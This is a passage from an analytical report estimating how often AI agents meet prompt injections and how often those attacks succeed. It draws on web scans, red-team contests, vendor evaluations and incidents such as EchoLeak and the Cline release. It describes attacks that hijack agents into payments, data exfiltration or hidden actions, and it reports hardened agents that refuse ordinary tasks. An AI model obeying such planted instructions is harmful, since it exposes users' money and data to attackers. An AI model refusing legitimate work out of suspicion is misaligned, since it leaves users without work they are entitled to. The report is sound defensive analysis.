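The researchers added another 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search services for machines connected to the internet. They searched only for pages that matched the phrases, so the extra cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are, but they help to describe what people use injections for. In the combined collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction for the model to output random numbers.

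Website operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the archive. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had put on a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions. The typical author is therefore someone who objects to AI programs reading their own site, rather than a thief. The table gives the apparent purposes of the injections in the combined collection, and an injection can have more than one.

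| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or the system around it | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections are only requests for nonsense, but 157 contain commands that could delete files or databases if an agent were able to run them and did. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine were aimed at the maker's standing instructions and four at other secrets.

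Many of these injections are old. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the affected pages and found that 66% of the pages archived a year before already contained an injection. Because they started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, this figure leaves out any that appeared and vanished in between. By January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the injections in the ordinary body of a page.

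### From pages to encounters

Dividing 9,676 pages by 1.2 billion gives about 8 per million. An agent that reads 200 random pages a day reads 73,000 a year, so its expected number of encounters is

$$73{,}000 \times \frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.6$$

At that rate, the agent would meet one page with an injection every 20 months, usually a prank or a site owner's objection to scraping. It would meet an attempt to extract data only about once every 1,600 years, even if all ten pages with such attempts came from the archive.

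Few agents would see anything close to the average. Only one host in 87,000 has any of the 9,676 pages, and one of those hosts has 548 pages with the same template. Most agents would go years without encountering an injection, but an agent working through an affected site could encounter hundreds in an afternoon. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond the 100,000th. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among some of the popular domains, so an agent that searches for jobs or shops online probably encounters more injections than one that summarizes the news.

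The software around the model also determines what text reaches it. About 45% of the injections in the archive were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. If an agent's browsing tool discards headers, none of those injections reaches the model.

### Trials with the collected injections

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models obeyed the injections they had found. They picked 100 distinct injections at random, each with one of the pages that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every answer.

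| Form of the page | Runs that followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML (the page's source code) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups. The researchers think this is because HTML and snapshots preserve signs that a passage was invisible to human readers, while conversion to plain text removes them, so the injection looks to the model like any other paragraph.

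The errors arose mainly because some pages were too long for the models, so the failed runs don't show that a model resisted an injection. Leaving them out raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4% and the rate for raw responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%, so the failures explain little of the difference. The plain-text figure may also be too low because text extraction removes anything in a header, which may have left the model with no injection to obey in some of those runs.

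Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their runs and followed it in 0.6%. In six runs across all the models, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

An agent that reads random pages as plain text would encounter 0.6 injections a year and obey 3.9% of them, or one every 43 years, and the usual result would be a spoiled summary. This figure is rough because the trials gave rare injections the same weight as common ones. The tested models also had no tools. A model that follows an injected instruction to write nonsense might still refuse one to send money, and Khodayari and colleagues caution that complete agents could be more or less susceptible than the models they tested. Still, the injections in this collection pose little risk to someone who wants an agent only to summarize ordinary web pages.

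### Attackers choose their readers

The calculation assumes that pages reach the agent at random. An attacker tries to make sure they don't.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as documentation for a Python package. Its makers filled it with search terms to make it rank highly in searches for the package or for help installing it. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 payment as a routine step towards getting an access key. The site is a negligible fraction of the web, but an agent that searches for that package may find it at the top of the results.

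Zscaler, a security company, tested the site on 26 models. It gave each agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, in a closed environment without real money. Four of the models made the payment. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models judged it legitimate when they had no official page for comparison, but none did when Zscaler supplied one. Checking a site against a known address may therefore protect an agent, though the test involved only one fake site.

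It helps to count separately the items that attackers can steer towards the agent:

$$\text{encounters per year} = N_r a_r + N_t a_t$$

*N* and *a* are as before, with *r* for random items and *t* for items that attackers can target. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the agent's 73,000 pages come from searches that attackers try to influence, and that one in 500 of these pages is hostile. The agent would then meet about 1.5 hostile pages a year among these 730, all of them malicious. That is more than twice the 0.6 injections of every kind, malicious or not, that it would meet in 73,000 random pages.

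Email gives attackers even more control, because a sender can pick the recipient. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals on closed forums advertise tools that produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. The invitations are a particular problem for a mailbox assistant. Some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant asked to summarize the week would read an invitation even if the owner had not accepted it.

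Although Proofpoint sells email security, it says it has not seen the hidden-text technique used regularly or on a large scale, and it describes the tools as experimental. Underhill dates the research to July 2026. An advertisement shows that a seller hopes for customers, but there may be few. If the tools become profitable, though, a subscriber could add thousands of recipients at almost no cost, and *a* could rise quickly for people who had never received a hostile message.

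Because attackers choose whom to target, the average share of hostile emails across all mailboxes may not match the share in any one of them. If 1,000 owners each receive 20,000 emails a year and one email in 10,000 is hostile, each owner could receive two hostile messages. But ten owners who handle other people's money could also receive 200 each while the other 990 receive none. It therefore helps for an owner to consider which group they are more likely to be in. A payroll office, for example, is a more likely target than a retired teacher.

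### What threat hunters have found

Google searched the same public archive for its own report in April 2026. It looked for matching phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and then had people review them. It found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to push a business up the search results, and attempts to keep AI programs away. One site tried to lure AI programs to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts at data theft, which were generally cruder than the rest, and the example it gives was a site owner's experiment. It did not see significant use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

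Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive, and its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, which matter because a rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,320 could not. If the growth were real and continued at the same pace, the number would triple in a year. That would matter to a buyer who already had a good estimate of *a*, but it is small compared with the thousandfold disagreement over its starting value.

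Security companies have found more serious attempts by looking where they expect trouble. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 post by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The post also describes twelve other cases from the company's monitoring data, including pages that tried to make an agent send $5,000 to an attacker's account, make a donation or buy running shoes. Unit 42 concludes that web-based injection is "no longer merely theoretical", but it knows of no confirmed success against an advertising checker in actual use.

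The most common aim in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. These are shares of the cases Unit 42 detected. It does not report how many pages it examined, so readers cannot calculate an encounter rate. The same post recommends four Palo Alto Networks products.

The share of injections that counts as malicious also depends on who classifies them. Unit 42 grades severity by what would happen if the instruction worked, so it rates a line on a personal website telling an agent to delete its database as "critical". Google puts such commands in its malicious category but thinks the example it shows is unlikely to succeed, and Kaspersky's analysts took one for a joke. Injections with destructive commands make up about 1% of the collection by Khodayari and colleagues and 14.2% of Unit 42's. Both shares may be accurate, since the first collection comes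 mostly from an archive of the general web and the second from a security company's detections. For *a*, a buyer should count an instruction as hostile if it could hurt them with the access their own agent has, so a command to delete files wouldn't count if the agent can't run commands.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, another security vendor, presents ten examples from live websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one spelled out a complete PayPal transaction for agents that can make payments, and another looked like a test to find out which AI systems are vulnerable. Forcepoint's researchers thought templates shared between domains pointed to organized tooling, but neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A later Forcepoint page calls the ten examples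 "working attacks", but finding them on websites doesn't show that they worked.

Readers who tally such reports can count the same attack twice. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's March cases also appears in Zscaler's July list of linked sites. Retellings can also exaggerate the harm. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, says clearly that Zscaler tested the models in a sandbox. But a machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". Zscaler reports no victim. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the sums the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams.

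### What the scans miss

Common Crawl collects pages that anyone can open, so it leaves out private mail and shared documents. It also skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes most social media. Much of what personal assistants read comes from these sources. Google knows of injections on social media but has left them for a separate study.

Searching by phrase misses attackers who avoid familiar wording, along with most injections in other languages or inside images, so the searches were likely to turn up crude and repetitive attacks. This partly explains why Google reports low sophistication and why Khodayari and colleagues report that a few templates dominate. Both acknowledge that their searches are incomplete, and Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

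A site can also show an instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler, so no scan of stored pages would detect the instruction.

If the search caught one injection in ten, an agent reading random pages would meet about six a year instead of 0.6. Even this correction may understate the risk, because it assumes the missed injections resemble the ones found. A careful thief has more reason than a prankster to use unusual wording and hide from crawlers, so the missed injections may well include a larger share of dangerous ones.

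The evidence for email is scattered observations. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a post by the security company Darktrace, puts the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at a handful, though it otherwise warns about the danger to companies. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* covers a phishing email with hidden text that seemed to target the AI tools security teams use to sort alerts. The researcher who analysed it could not rule out meaningless filler or a false flag. Neither source gives the number of emails examined, so *a* for a mailbox is still a guess.

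An owner can narrow the guess a little by searching their own mail. If a search of *n* emails finds no hostile instructions, the hostile share is probably below 3/*n*, a standard 95% upper confidence limit. For last year's 20,000 emails, that limit is 1.5 in 10,000, or three hostile messages a year. With the earlier invented figures of a $5,000 benefit and a $50,000 loss, the break-even success rate would then be at least 3.3%.

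The search is most useful for correcting a very high estimate. If one email in a thousand were hostile, the year's mail would contain about 20, so finding none would be strong evidence against that rate. At one in 10,000, a year's mail would average two hostile emails and contain none about 14% of the time by chance. The search can miss well-disguised messages, as the web scans do. It also covers a year in which the owner had no assistant to attack, and much of that year's mail may have arrived before the criminal tools went on sale.

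## How often an injected instruction works

The injections collected from the public web were mostly pranks by people who made little effort to get past defences. To estimate *s*, the chance that a hostile instruction works, a buyer needs tests in which the attackers tried hard to succeed. Researchers report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for agents range from zero to more than 95%. The choice of model explains part of that range, but the attacker's persistence and the agent's task can matter just as much.

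### A test in which almost every attack on Claude failed

In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. Trajectory Labs compared three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as exposing private data or making a fraudulent payment.

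| Agent and permission setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, all approvals bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode adds two checks to the model's own resistance. One scans fetched material and warns the model about anything that looks like a planted instruction. The other, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto-review in Codex has a second model review certain commands.

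The Claude models resisted almost all injection attempts even without auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160, so the drop to zero is weak evidence that auto mode helped. Auto-review made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting successes from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts.

Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the table, so no model in the table faced attacks tuned on it. The testers gave both products the same browser connection, which left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. Someone who uses Codex with OpenAI's extension may therefore be safer than the table shows. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review in the week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the result.

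Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved prompt injection for Claude Code users, but he wants more independent confirmation. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported a few successful injections in small samples of runs against a configuration that had scored zero.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the auto mode classifier separately in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and counted how many the classifier missed. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to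 7%.

An injection succeeds only if the model obeys it and the classifier then misses the harmful action, so the 7% alone doesn't estimate *s*. If the model obeyed 2% of hostile instructions (an invented figure) and the classifier missed 7% of the resulting actions, *s* would be 0.14%. Multiplying the rates assumes that the two failures are independent. But a request that looks legitimate enough to fool the model may also fool the classifier, and then *s* would be closer to 2%. Anthropic also warns against applying the 7% to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

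### What zero successes can rule out

A test with no successes doesn't prove that *s* is zero. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *s* of working, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The largest *s* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-s)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded very slightly. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. It also gave the limit on hostile mail for an owner who searches last year's messages and finds none.

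For 720 failed attempts, the limit is 0.42%. But the ten runs of each scenario aren't independent, because a model that recognizes a planted instruction the first time will probably recognize it the next nine times. If all ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. A standard correction for repeated measurements gives the effective number of trials:

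$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). The table applies this formula to the 720 attempts.

| Correlation between runs | Effective trials | 95% upper limit on *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

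The correlation can't be estimated from a test in which every run had the same result, but figures for an earlier model suggest that it can be high. VentureBeat reports them from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document about testing and safety that the developer published with the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, they would have succeeded in practically every case. Some cases must have been much harder to break than others, so the number of different scenarios in a test is more informative than the number of runs.

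The same rule shows how many independent failed injections, with no successes, a buyer needs to see. In the earlier example, the mailbox owner's break-even success rate was 5%, and 60 failed injections would be enough to put the limit there. The accountant who handles clients' payments had a break-even rate of 0.25% and would need 1,200. A record like Trajectory Labs' would be long enough for the mailbox owner even if only the scenarios were independent, but too short for the accountant even if every run were independent.

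All these limits assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Further runs of the same scenarios can't check that assumption. If a share *u* of the attacks that reach an agent use techniques missing from the test, then

$$s = (1-u)\,s_{\text{tested}} + u\,s_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose that one hostile email in ten uses a new technique and that half of those succeed (both figures are invented). Then *s* is at least 5%, the mailbox owner's break-even rate, even if the tested attacks never work. Attackers can also change *u*, because they have a reason to abandon familiar techniques that stop working. A good defence may therefore help make its own test results out of date.

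### The public email challenge

One experiment came close to testing the mailbox assistant. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an assistant built on OpenClaw an email address, posted the address on Hacker News and invited people to make the assistant reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions as its defence. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. By June the total had passed 6,000 attempts from some 2,000 people, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). Nobody got the secret. Irarrázaval spent $500 on the model, and Google suspended his account because so much mail was arriving.

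The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05% if all 6,000 attempts were independent, or 0.15% if only the 2,000 people were independent of each other. Both are below the accountant's break-even rate. But the conditions favoured the assistant in several ways, and Irarrázaval himself pointed out some of them.

Most people sent a single attempt, or several variations at once, and the assistant rarely replied, so they had little feedback to learn from. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with it would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations. He wanted it to answer every message, but that cost too much. He also expects that a weaker model would have done worse.

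Around the 500th email, the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a coordinated security exercise. It began to skip messages that looked like further attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Critics on Hacker News said that the assistant also read messages in batches, so 20 crude attacks might expose a subtle one beside them. In an ordinary mailbox, a lone hostile message arrives among invoices and newsletters. Irarrázaval agreed that the volume of attacks affected the exercise, and said he might one day give each email to a fresh assistant.

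Other readers wanted evidence that the assistant could still do useful work, since a program that ignored all its mail would also leak nothing. The challenge did not measure how well the assistant handled legitimate requests. The assistant's instructions also named the file it had to protect, but an owner can't list every sensitive sentence in an archive of 50,000 messages.

The same model did much worse on a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that on the graphical interface attacks had succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. An owner could reasonably conclude from the challenge that casual attackers will rarely succeed by email against a strong model. That doesn't apply to an assistant that also operates a web browser, or to an attacker who prepares carefully. Willison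 similarly says that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee against a more sophisticated one.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Companies also train agents on attacks that automated tools have found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more of these attacks make better training. It compared two tools that learn to write injections by trial and error, using each to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks.

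One tool, PISmith, broke into 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other, RL-Hammer, broke into 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The most successful kind against each copy hijacked it in 47.5% of tasks for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

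As Zorz notes, the difference is 19 versus 11 tasks out of 40, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already beat the unprotected model. The larger collection did worse in three of the four experiments, but the gaps in the other three experiments were only one or two tasks in either direction. These results are weak evidence that extra attacks make an agent weaker, though they better support the conclusion that thousands of extra attacks may fail to make it stronger.

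To find out why, He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, ignoring details such as names and account numbers. They then used a statistical method to reduce thousands of descriptions to a short list of techniques, chosen so that a mixture of a few could approximate each description. Another model rated how well the techniques found so far explained a separate set of attacks, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

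On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two rounds. The scores would have kept rising if the tools had kept discovering relevant techniques. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers haven't compared the model's ratings with human judgements, and they don't claim that narrow coverage fully explains the weaker defence.

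Repetition also affects the rule of three. Suppose a vendor reports 7,000 failed attacks that use only 20 techniques (an invented number). If each technique either always works or always fails, the upper limit on *s* is about 14%, whereas treating the attacks as independent would give 0.04%. If a vendor publishes only the number of attacks, the buyer cannot tell which limit is closer to the truth.

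PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attacking tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that the list doesn't already explain. Its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. Ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the two small models trained on the more varied collection. Attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times did better, succeeding on up to four of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Even if a model withstood all 40, the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as about 7%. The attackers also ran on a small model, and ones with a larger budget might succeed more often.

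Training can also make an agent less useful. Using the two older tools' collections reduced the share of ordinary tasks that another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed from 40% to between 15% and 30%. The researchers think a hardened agent can learn to give up whenever outside text looks suspicious. Training with PIPETTE did not reduce Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks, which was 62% before training and 65% after. A buyer should therefore estimate *s* and the benefit *B* for the same configuration, because one with a low *s* may have little or no *B*.

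### Attackers who revise their attempts

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, which don't change in response to the agent. An adaptive attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

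Two of the defences relied on how the prompt was worded and arranged. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online contest also found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether an attacker with a large computing budget and knowledge of how each defence works could break it. They did not consider how often anyone would try. They also tested each defence by itself, on models that are now at least a year old. The 95% is therefore not an estimate of *s* for a mailbox, but it is a strong reason to distrust a near-zero score from a fixed test, since most of the 12 defences had such a score.

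How far such results apply to a mailbox depends on what the attacker can learn. A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually gets no answer, and can't tell whether the model resisted the message or a spam filter removed it. But attackers can buy a popular assistant, revise an attack against their own copy until it works, and then send it to other people. They can't reproduce a victim's settings or the other messages in the mailbox, so some attacks that work in testing will fail when sent.

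A contest run by the security company Gray Swan gives some idea of what people can do with that kind of preparation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, they had to get an email assistant that was looking for urgent messages to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

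About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including rough drafts that a real attacker might never send. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack to the judges, and 12.8% of the roughly 67,600 attacks they submitted succeeded. The 12.8% figure leaves out many attacks that participants could see had failed.

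For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended. They also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues consider the results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not a measure of how often attacks happen. The bound doesn't cover attackers who build up to the request over several messages, the kind Irarrázaval was most worried about.

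Training can make adaptive attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a successful attack on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took an average of 109 queries and cost $5.92 before the researchers hardened the model. Afterwards it took 227 queries and cost $34.90. These averages leave out failed searches, so an attacker would pay more for each success. But even several hundred dollars would hardly deter someone hoping to steal $50,000, especially if they could reuse the attack on many mailboxes.

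The researchers examined 140 attacks that still succeeded in one set of tests. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's own task. An owner who checks only whether the morning summary arrives would have no reason to suspect those attacks.

### The scores that developers publish

Developers now include results from Gray Swan's attacks in their system cards. The table's figures for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, come from a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

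| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 20.0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against Astra, on 1,810 attacks taken from Gray Swan's contests. The same card gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison. The two companies must have used different attacks or settings, so comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack.

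In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate fell only about threefold. The first rate is per attempt and the second is per group of 15 attempts, but this explains little of the gap. If the attempts were independent, the Gray Swan rate per attempt would have fallen only 3.5-fold.

A likelier explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red to generate its own tests. A model should do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against, so the outside test is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in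 real use.

Earlier agents were especially vulnerable to prompt injection while browsing, and the reported progress is large. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks is about 2.3%. This is a good result for most buyers, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic has solved the problem.

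For a buyer, the difference between one attempt and 15 may matter more than the ranking of the models. Suppose a mailbox assistant performs as Opus 5 did on Gray Swan's attacks, and its owner receives two hostile emails a year from different senders. Each email has a 0.2% chance of success, so at $50,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is 2 × 0.2% × $50,000, or $200 a year, far below the assistant's $5,000 benefit. If each sender instead makes 15 attempts, their chance of success rises to 2.0% and the expected loss to $2,000 a year, but the owner should still adopt the assistant because the benefit is larger.

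The accountant, who would lose $1 million, has an expected loss of $4,000 a year from single emails, slightly less than the benefit. Persistent senders raise the expected loss to $40,000, eight times the benefit. The accountant is a more likely target and so should use the higher figure.

Gray Swan built the first version of this benchmark from attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, so an ordinary hostile email would probably succeed less often than these rates suggest. An attacker who had practiced on the accountant's brand of assistant could succeed more often.

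## Which demonstrated attacks have become real harm

An attacker who practises on a popular assistant may have a good chance of hijacking it, but very few people outside research are publicly known to have done so. By December 2026 there were many demonstrations against products in everyday use, and two well-documented cases of an outsider apparently using prompt injection to cause harm. In February 2026 someone published a tampered release of the coding agent Cline that installed an unwanted program on users' computers. In May a thief took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, though most of it was later returned.

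### Demonstrations on products in use

Researchers carried out the attacks in this table on working products. None of the accounts reports a victim.

| Product | Entry point | Agent's access | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, "EchoLeak" (2025) | Email | The user's work data | Data sent out without a click | Patched |
| Superhuman (January 2026) | Email | The rest of the mailbox | Dozens of emails sent to a form the attacker could read | Fixed |
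| Bunq's banking assistant (April 2026) | Description on a €0.02 bank transfer | The customer's transactions | A convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app | Bunq worked with the researchers on it |
| Manus (2026) | Email | A Gmail account and a place to run code | Code from the email ran | Patched |
| Copilot for Word (July 2026) | A document used as source material | The document being drafted | Draft altered, and the instruction copied into it | No complete fix |
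| Microsoft Copilot, "ReLeak" (December 2026) | Email | The mailbox | Data sent out with almost no action by the user | Patched |

A patch often closes one route and leaves others open. EchoLeak got data out through images that load automatically, so Microsoft restricted the images a browser may fetch. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, researchers at Cato AI Labs then built ReLeak using other Microsoft services that would still contact outside addresses. They also found that Copilot refused a direct instruction in an email but followed a disguised one. Microsoft fixed all three ReLeak flaws, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone had exploited them.

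The Word attack is the only one in the table known to lack a full fix. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy, who found it, gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing. A document that carries the instruction can pass it to each new document that Copilot helps write, and those can pass it on again. In a real attack, the number of hostile documents could grow without further work by the attacker, and they would arrive from colleagues, so a rule against opening strangers' documents would give little protection. Other researchers have built an email version that forwards itself to the victim's contacts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists it as a laboratory demonstration that nobody has seen in the wild.

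The attack on Bunq required little access. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) explains that the assistant only had to read the transfer's description when the customer asked about recent transactions. It then presented the attacker's message as part of its answer, so the customer, rather than the assistant, might have handed something over. An attacker could have reached any of Bunq's more than 20 million customers for two cents. The account comes from Blue41, which sells security for AI agents.

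Warnings to the user can also come too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus told the owner about the malicious email only after running the code. The researchers used a harmless test program, so they showed that an outsider could run code on Manus's systems, but not what a thief could have taken from them.

Some demonstrated attacks also bypass settings that companies rely on. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which an AI office assistant sent out task records and internal documents despite organization-level limits on web searches. A buyer who relies on such a setting for protection should check whether anyone has tested it.

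All of this is evidence about *s*, the chance that an attack works, for the version the researchers tested. It provides very little evidence about *a*, because the only hostile email known to have reached the product came from a researcher.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new bug report on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while handling it. The workflow could not change Cline's code directly, but it shared stored files with a nightly job that published new versions and held the credentials to do so.

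The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that a stranger could exploit this arrangement through a bug report. He tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and it worked every time. *Clinejection*, which he published as adnanthekhan, lists his attempts to tell Cline. He filed a private report and sent an email on 1 January 2026, followed up on 8 January, wrote to the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, but received no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

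Cline also began replacing the exposed credentials. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a store for editor extensions. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens, but it had not revoked the exposed npm token.

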